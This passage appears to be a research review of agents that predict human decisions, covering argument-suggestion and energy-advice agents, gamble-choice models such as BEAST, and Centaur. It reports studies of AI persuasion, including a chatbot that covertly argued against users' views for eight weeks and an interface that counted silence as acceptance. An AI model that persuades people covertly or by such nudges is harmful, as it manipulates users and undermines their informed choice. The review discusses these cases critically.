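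In the table below, "used" is the share of a user's arguments that came from the agent's suggestions, averaged over chats. The last column shows how many users rated the agent's benefit as positive or very positive. The shares and the main benefit counts come from the 2016 paper, and the remaining counts come from Rosenfeld's lecture.

| What the agent suggested | Used | Reported a benefit |
|---|---|---|
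| Two predicted arguments and the closest other one (PRH) | 62% | 17 of 17 |
| The three closest arguments | 47% | 12 of 17 |
| Three predicted arguments, none already used | 26% | 12 of 17 |
| Three predicted arguments, repeats allowed | 19% | 5 of 17 |
| Justified arguments, closest first | 11% | 4 of 17 |
| Random arguments | 10% | 3 of 17 |
| The three least related arguments | 3% | 1 of 17 |
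| Transfer learning, alone | 25% | 10 of 34, |
| Transfer learning plus the closest argument | 42% | both together |

PRH did significantly better than the other eight on both measures. People used suggestions of the predicted arguments only about half as often as suggestions of the closest ones, even though the learned model had beaten the distance rule by 14 to 19 points at predicting what people would say.

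Rosenfeld and Kraus suspect that predicted arguments strengthen people's existing views but can seem trite, so people feel unoriginal using them. That would explain why people who liked the agent still ignored much of its advice. The model may also have been less accurate here, since it was trained on chats limited to a fixed list of arguments and these chats were free-form. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

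PRH may work just because its two kinds of suggestion cover two kinds of next argument. Its 62% is less than the 26% and 47% added together, so its success doesn't require the two kinds of suggestion to reinforce each other.

The test was small, with seventeen chats per agent on a single topic, and Rosenfeld and Kraus did not assess whether the suggestions improved the discussion. They find it encouraging that no user of any agent reported a negative benefit, but this was true even for the agent that made random suggestions, so the participants may just have been polite.

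### The same model in two cars

Rosenfeld's two maxims are that a model is only as good as the performance of the agent using it, and that a mediocre model may be good enough. An experiment with a car's climate control is a good test of both because two agents in it used the same prediction model.

Rosenfeld, Azaria and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Advice in Automobile Climate Control Systems*, wanted an agent that would persuade drivers to use less energy on cooling. Drivers mostly want to be comfortable, and if the agent asks for too much, they may ignore it for the rest of the trip.

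The researchers first collected 436 reactions to advice from 38 people. To predict whether a driver would accept a new suggestion, their model found the 21 most similar cases and used the share that had ended in acceptance as the probability. The model was right 78% of the time, only slightly better than the 74% it would have achieved by always predicting acceptance, since drivers had accepted 324 of the 436 suggestions. It identified only 59% of the rejections.

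One agent, SAP, used the model to score each possible suggestion on its own merits. It weighed the energy the setting would consume against the probability that the driver would accept it. The other, MACS, planned ahead. For each suggestion it considered both possible reactions and added up

P(accept) × (energy now + expected energy later) + P(reject) × (energy now + expected energy later)

with the energy figures depending on the reaction. It then chose the suggestion with the lowest total. The "later" terms allowed for the driver's record of accepting advice, so they could include the cost of annoying someone now.

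Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the agents on 45 new drivers, 15 with each agent and 15 with no advice. The drivers sat in a parked electric car in a hot garage for three ten-minute sessions and played a bus-driving game on a phone. Drivers with MACS used 33% less energy than drivers without advice. Drivers with SAP used 5% less, which was not a significant difference.

SAP suggested larger cuts in consumption than MACS but achieved less. Its suggestions would have reduced consumption by 33.7% on average, against 23.1% for MACS, but drivers looked at only 64% of them, compared with 84% for MACS. The prediction model did not cause the shortfall, as its accuracy on the new drivers was 76%, almost the same as before.

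The result supports the advice about mediocre models. A planner needs rough probabilities more than correct yes-or-no answers, and a rejected suggestion does less harm than sending ranger patrols to the wrong place. The maxim about performance is too strong if taken literally, because the same model would be good in one car and bad in the other. It works better as advice to test the whole agent, since neither the model's accuracy nor one agent's failure is enough to judge the model.

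The 33% figure is less certain than it looks. The significance test treated three sessions from each of 45 drivers as 135 independent observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

### Changing the listener's mind

PRH helps people say what they want to say. Rosenfeld and Kraus's next step was SPA, a 2016 agent that argues with a person directly to try to change their mind. It combines a network of arguments with a learned model of how people respond, and it plans several moves ahead, much as MACS does. It may therefore choose an argument that leads to a useful reply over one that is more convincing by itself. In two field experiments with more than 100 people in total, SPA persuaded people significantly more often than a baseline agent did and no worse than people persuaded each other. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a real difference between SPA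 and human persuaders in either direction.

A decade later, chatbots do better than this without such methods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

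These systems had no separate model of the listener. The researchers told the AI to supply information, and in the charity experiment it used the same strategy with everyone, which was to explain what a donation achieves. A language model reads and answers what a person writes, so it may still adapt in ways that nobody programmed. But the AI's main advantage seems to have been the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters.

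Some direct evidence suggests that knowing the listener adds little. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring messages to people nor letting them interact with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. These results suggest that predicting the listener is not necessary for strong persuasion, though they don't rule out a benefit from a very good model of the individual, of the kind SPA was meant to have.

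The effects also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

Another obstacle is getting people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This chatbot did use each person's prior opinion. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive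 conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the political risk.

### Whose goal does the prediction serve?

The climate-control adviser is a mild example of why Rosenfeld and Kraus call predicting decisions both beneficial and problematic. It saves energy and could extend an electric car's range. But it works by estimating what drivers will put up with and using that estimate to pursue a goal they only partly share.

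Some of the adviser's influence also came from the design of its screen. The button showed how much energy a suggestion would save, but drivers saw the new settings only after pressing it. They then had ten seconds to object, and silence counted as acceptance. A designer can use people's tendency to leave things as they are to raise the acceptance rate without giving them a better reason to accept.

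Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. By that standard, PRH seems to do its user little harm, because the user sees the suggestions and decides whether to type them. The covert chatbot is much harder to defend, even though it achieved very little.

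The distinction is less reassuring when people can inspect the reasons but can't judge them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. They conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience.

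## Predicting choices between gambles

Choices between gambles are one of the best-studied topics in behavioral economics, so they are a good test of the claim that theory and data predict better together. *Psychological Forest* (Plonsky, Erev and colleagues, 2017) compares them to the fruit fly in biology. A gamble consists only of payoffs and probabilities, so a researcher can state it exactly, calculate what each theory predicts and produce as many variations as needed.

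Researchers hope the results will carry over to messier decisions. Plonsky and colleagues give the example of an insurer that offers a discount to drivers who carry a recording device. For each safety violation, the insurer could deduct $0.10 from the discount, or $10 with a probability of 1%. The average cost of a violation is the same either way, and the insurer wants to know which scheme would lead to fewer violations.

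### Three for certain, or probably four

Suppose someone can choose between 3 points for certain and a gamble that gives 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected value, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points.

Prospect theory replaces each payoff x with a subjective value v(x) and each probability p with a decision weight w(p). With the parameters from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the formulas for gains are

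v(x) = x^0.88

w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

The sure 3 is worth 3^0.88 = 2.63. The gamble's payoff has a value of 4^0.88 = 3.39, but its probability of 0.8 gets a weight of only 0.61, so the gamble is worth 2.06 and the theory favors the sure 3. The weighting makes the difference here. With the value curve alone, the gamble would still win, at 0.8 × 3.39 = 2.71. (For gambles with several outcomes, the 1992 version applies the weights to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount.)

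Most people prefer certainty in choices like this. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 78% took a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45. But the theory as stated only ranks the options. To predict that 78% would take the sure $30, a researcher has to add noise to the choice, as quantal response does.

### Turning a theory into features

Psychological Forest, a hybrid model, used data from the 2015 prediction competition in which Noti and colleagues' hybrid finished 14th. In the competition's experiments, 446 paid participants each faced 30 of 150 problems and chose 25 times in each. They got no feedback on the first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both gambles had paid. Entrants could study 90 of the problems. For the other 60, they had to predict what share of people would choose each gamble in every block of five choices.

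The organizers' baseline theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), assumes that people estimate each option's expected value and also imagine a few possible outcomes, in ways that are partly biased. For instance, they may imagine the worst outcome, or treat all outcomes as equally likely. Plonsky and colleagues broke BEAST down into 13 features. Five of them are below, worked out for the gamble against the sure 3:

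| Psychological idea | Feature | Value | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compare average payoffs | Difference in expected value | 3.2 − 3 = 0.2 | Gamble |
| People avoid immediate regret | Chance that the gamble turns out better minus chance that it turns out worse | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Gamble |
| People neglect probabilities | Difference in average payoff if all outcomes were equally likely | 2 − 3 = −1 | Sure 3 |
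| People care about winning, not how much | Difference in the chance of a gain | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | Sure 3 |
| People expect the worst | Difference in worst outcomes | 0 − 3 = −3 | Sure 3 |

The features point to different choices, and a random forest determines how much each feature counts. This algorithm builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and averages their predictions. One tree might first test whether the difference in expected value is above 1 and, if it isn't, whether the worst outcomes differ by more than 2.

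Plonsky and colleagues compared this set of features with two others. The "objective" set contains just the numbers that define the problem. The "naive" set contains the differences in expected value, spread, worst outcome and best outcome, which any modeler might try. The error below is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual shares, and its square root gives a typical miss in percentage points.

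| Model | Error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.0762 | 28 |
| Forest, objective features | 0.0613 | 25 |
| Forest, naive features | 0.0156 | 12 |
| BEAST alone | 0.0099 | 10 |
| Forest, psychological features | 0.0098 | 10 |
| Competition winner, a refinement of BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 |
| Forest, all three sets | 0.0087 | 9 |
| Forest with BEAST's own prediction added | 0.0070 | 8 |

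Most of the improvement over the raw numbers came from the naive features, which rely more on arithmetic than on psychology. The psychological features also helped a good deal, since the best model without them had an error of 0.0142. Machine learning added less, as only the last random forest in the table was significantly better than BEAST alone. Neural networks given the psychological features did worse than BEAST.

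Plonsky and colleagues also used the psychological forest to test the theory. Its error rose from 0.0098 to 0.0168 without the features for expected value, and to 0.0155 without those for regret. The other ideas mattered little. The researchers conclude that people mainly respond to an option's expected value and to how often it turns out better.

For the insurer, this favors deducting $0.10 every time, because under the other scheme a violation costs nothing 99% of the time. Prospect theory favors the other scheme, because it gives a 1% chance several times its proper weight. The insurer is hypothetical, so neither recommendation has been tested on drivers.

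### The 2018 competition

Psychological Forest's designers already had the 2015 results when they built it. A second competition, CPC18, was a stricter test because the organizers kept the results for 60 of its 270 problems secret until the deadline. Twenty teams submitted models in time. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports that a hybrid won. It used the features from Psychological Forest, including BEAST's prediction, but replaced the random forest with gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. This model later became known as BEAST-GB.

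The winning model's score was equivalent to 23.7 observations, meaning that a researcher would have to watch about 24 people choose before their average predicted the next person better than the model did. The only entry that used no behavioral theory came 16th, with a score of 15.2. A purely behavioral model came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse than the winner. The winner's predictions also had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. Behavioral theory was close to essential in this competition, and adding machine learning improved predictions only slightly.

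A hybrid's accuracy also depends on which theory goes into it. On the 48 test problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, prospect theory had an error of 0.1406 without noise in the choice and 0.0198 with it, compared with 0.0100 for BEAST. Feeding each theory's prediction to a random forest reduced the error only slightly, to 0.0190 for prospect theory with noise and 0.0092 for BEAST, so the prospect theory hybrid still had about twice the error of the BEAST hybrid.

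*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) argues that researchers have been slow to take these results into account. Prospect theory assumes that people believe the stated odds and evaluate each option separately. The best models in both competitions assumed that people doubt the odds and use the description to recall what worked in similar situations. Yet citations of the original prospect theory papers kept rising. Erev helped create BEAST, so he is not a neutral judge, and the evidence is more mixed than the competitions suggest. Agassi and Plonsky (2024) note that another large comparison, by He, Analytis and Bhatia, found a variant of prospect theory to be the best model.

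### Does enough data make the theory unnecessary?

Bourgin and colleagues, who built the winning entry in 2018, also tried a different way of combining theory and data. A neural network trained only on the 2015 competition's raw data had an error of 0.0739, hardly better than always predicting 50%. They therefore gave the network some practice on a theory first:

1. They generated about 100,000 new problems and recorded BEAST's prediction for each.
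2. They trained the network to reproduce those predictions.
3. They continued training it on the small set of real human choices, changing it only slightly at each step.

This approach did not require breaking the theory into features by hand. It reduced the error to 0.0053 on the 2015 test, compared with 0.0070 for the best version of Psychological Forest. On the 2018 test, a similar network reached 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for the competition winner.

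Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 problems. With 1% of the training data, a network pretrained on BEAST had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for one without pretraining. With all the training data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. Pretraining on the theory meant that the network needed much less human data, but it no longer improved the predictions after about 10,000 problems.

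Large datasets can also lead researchers back to theory. Reichman and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a version of prospect theory predicted choices as well as an unconstrained neural network. In this version, the weighting of probabilities and the extra weight on losses varied with the context. A model with the right assumptions built in should also need less data to reach the same accuracy.

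Plonsky and colleagues (2025) found evidence that theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful. They tested BEAST-GB on two large datasets, where it outperformed neural networks and dozens of behavioral models. It also predicted well in experimental settings that were not in its training data. This is useful because people on Mechanical Turk choose more randomly than people in a laboratory, and a network trained on one group predicts the other less well.

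BEAST-GB's lead can be small, though. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, compared it with GPT-4o, a general language model that they trained further on the same choices. On 104 test problems from choices13k, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0092 or 0.0094 (the paper gives both) and GPT-4o had 0.0104, so BEAST-GB's predictions were typically closer by about half a percentage point. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might close the gap.

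### Gambles described in words

Marantz and Plonsky's main experiment makes a stronger case against hybrids. They point out that real choices seldom come with exact numbers, so they used 1,000 problems in which a language model had described the gambles without any. In one problem, the first option was 1 for certain, and the second was 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. Anyone who saw the numbers should take the second. But the text presented the first's consistency as an advantage and the second as suited to risk-takers, so a reader could reasonably choose the first.

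An average of 31 people answered each problem, and the researchers kept 100 problems for testing:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on the worded choices and on numerical ones | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o trained on the worded choices | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o trained on BEAST's predictions and the worded choices | 0.0123 |
| Untrained language model answering as a participant | 0.0170 |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
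| Features based on BEAST, extracted from the text | 0.0395 |

None of the three ways of using theory helped, including the practice method that had worked well for Bourgin and colleagues. Data on people's real choices between numerical gambles did help, so the two tasks have something in common.

The worst result may reflect poor measurement more than a poor theory. The experiment extracted each feature by using a language model to label which option was better in some respect, such as its worst case, or that neither was. These labels omit the size of the difference, and the worst case often can't be determined from the text. Some descriptions were also deliberately slanted for or against an option. A model trained on the text can detect the slant directly, but BEAST does not account for it. The experiment tested only one theory, but it shows that a hybrid can lose its advantage when the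 theory's inputs are not given directly.

### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025 under a different title, Binz, Akata and colleagues applied the language-model approach to much more than gambles. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and trained the open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict what each person did next. They left Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The data included choices13k and CPC18, and one of the paper's illustrations is the choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4.

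They measured accuracy on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Centaur averaged 0.50 on people who were not in its training data. Specialized cognitive models, including one based on prospect theory, averaged 0.32. If every task had two options, these scores would mean that Centaur gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 71%, and the cognitive models about 62%. Llama, a general language model, scored 0.36 without the extra training, slightly above the cognitive models' average.

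These scores aren't comparable with the errors from the competitions. Centaur uses a person's earlier choices in the experiment to predict the next one, while the competition entrants had to predict average behavior in advance. Beating a prospect theory model is also easier than beating BEAST-GB.

Centaur did generalize to some new tasks. In one experiment, which used a story about magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training data, it scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for a cognitive model. On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.05 for Llama.

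Critics mostly object to Binz and colleagues' claim that Centaur is a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error, because Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and could in principle be trained on any behavior, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about a task in which people choose a spaceship and then an alien to ask for treasure. Some people plan using their knowledge of where each ship usually goes, while others just repeat choices that won treasure. Centaur reproduces this mix of strategies but has no explicit mechanism for planning. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that models like Centaur are general at all.

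*Not Even Wrong* anticipates the reply that Centaur predicts people very well without any cognitive mechanisms. This reply is a weak defense of a theory of the mind, but accurate prediction is nearly enough for an agent that only needs a forecast. Rosenfeld and Kraus set aside the question of how people decide for much the same reason. Generality is a more practical worry, because someone has to describe a situation in words before Centaur can predict what people will do in it.

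The same tension affects the competitions. Erev and colleagues concede that a complex winning model may explain little. They suggest further competitions in which entrants describe their models on one page and are judged partly on how well others understand the models.

### What gambles leave out

People in a conversation think of their own options instead of choosing from a researcher's list, as they do in a gambling experiment. The competition entries also predicted what share of a group would choose each gamble, whereas an agent talking to one person has to predict that person's choice. Even with a perfect forecast that 60% of the group will choose one gamble, an agent that predicts that choice for everyone will be wrong about four people in ten.

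Traffic also differs in that drivers have little time and nobody tells them the odds. The competitions partly reproduced these conditions, since some problems hid the probabilities and most choices followed feedback. But the participants always knew they were choosing between two gambles, whereas a driver who speeds may not be thinking about the insurer's deduction.

Bargaining is even less like choosing between gambles, because a gamble doesn't respond to the person choosing it. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) examined more than 90,000 choices in games where the payoff depends on another player's move. How well people reasoned about the other player varied greatly with the complexity of the game, which experiments with gambles could not have shown. Players made one move in each game and did not negotiate, so the data don't cover offers, promises or threats.

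Complex tasks may also lack a theory precise enough to build a hybrid on. In the 2012 study that anticipated these hybrids, Avi Rosenfeld and colleagues found that psychological models and machine learning gave nearly identical results in simple tasks. In complex tasks such as negotiation, it was unclear which action the psychological models predicted, and machine learning was less accurate than in simple ones. Adding psychological features to the learning algorithms still improved the predictions significantly, so the evidence for hybrids extends beyond gambles.
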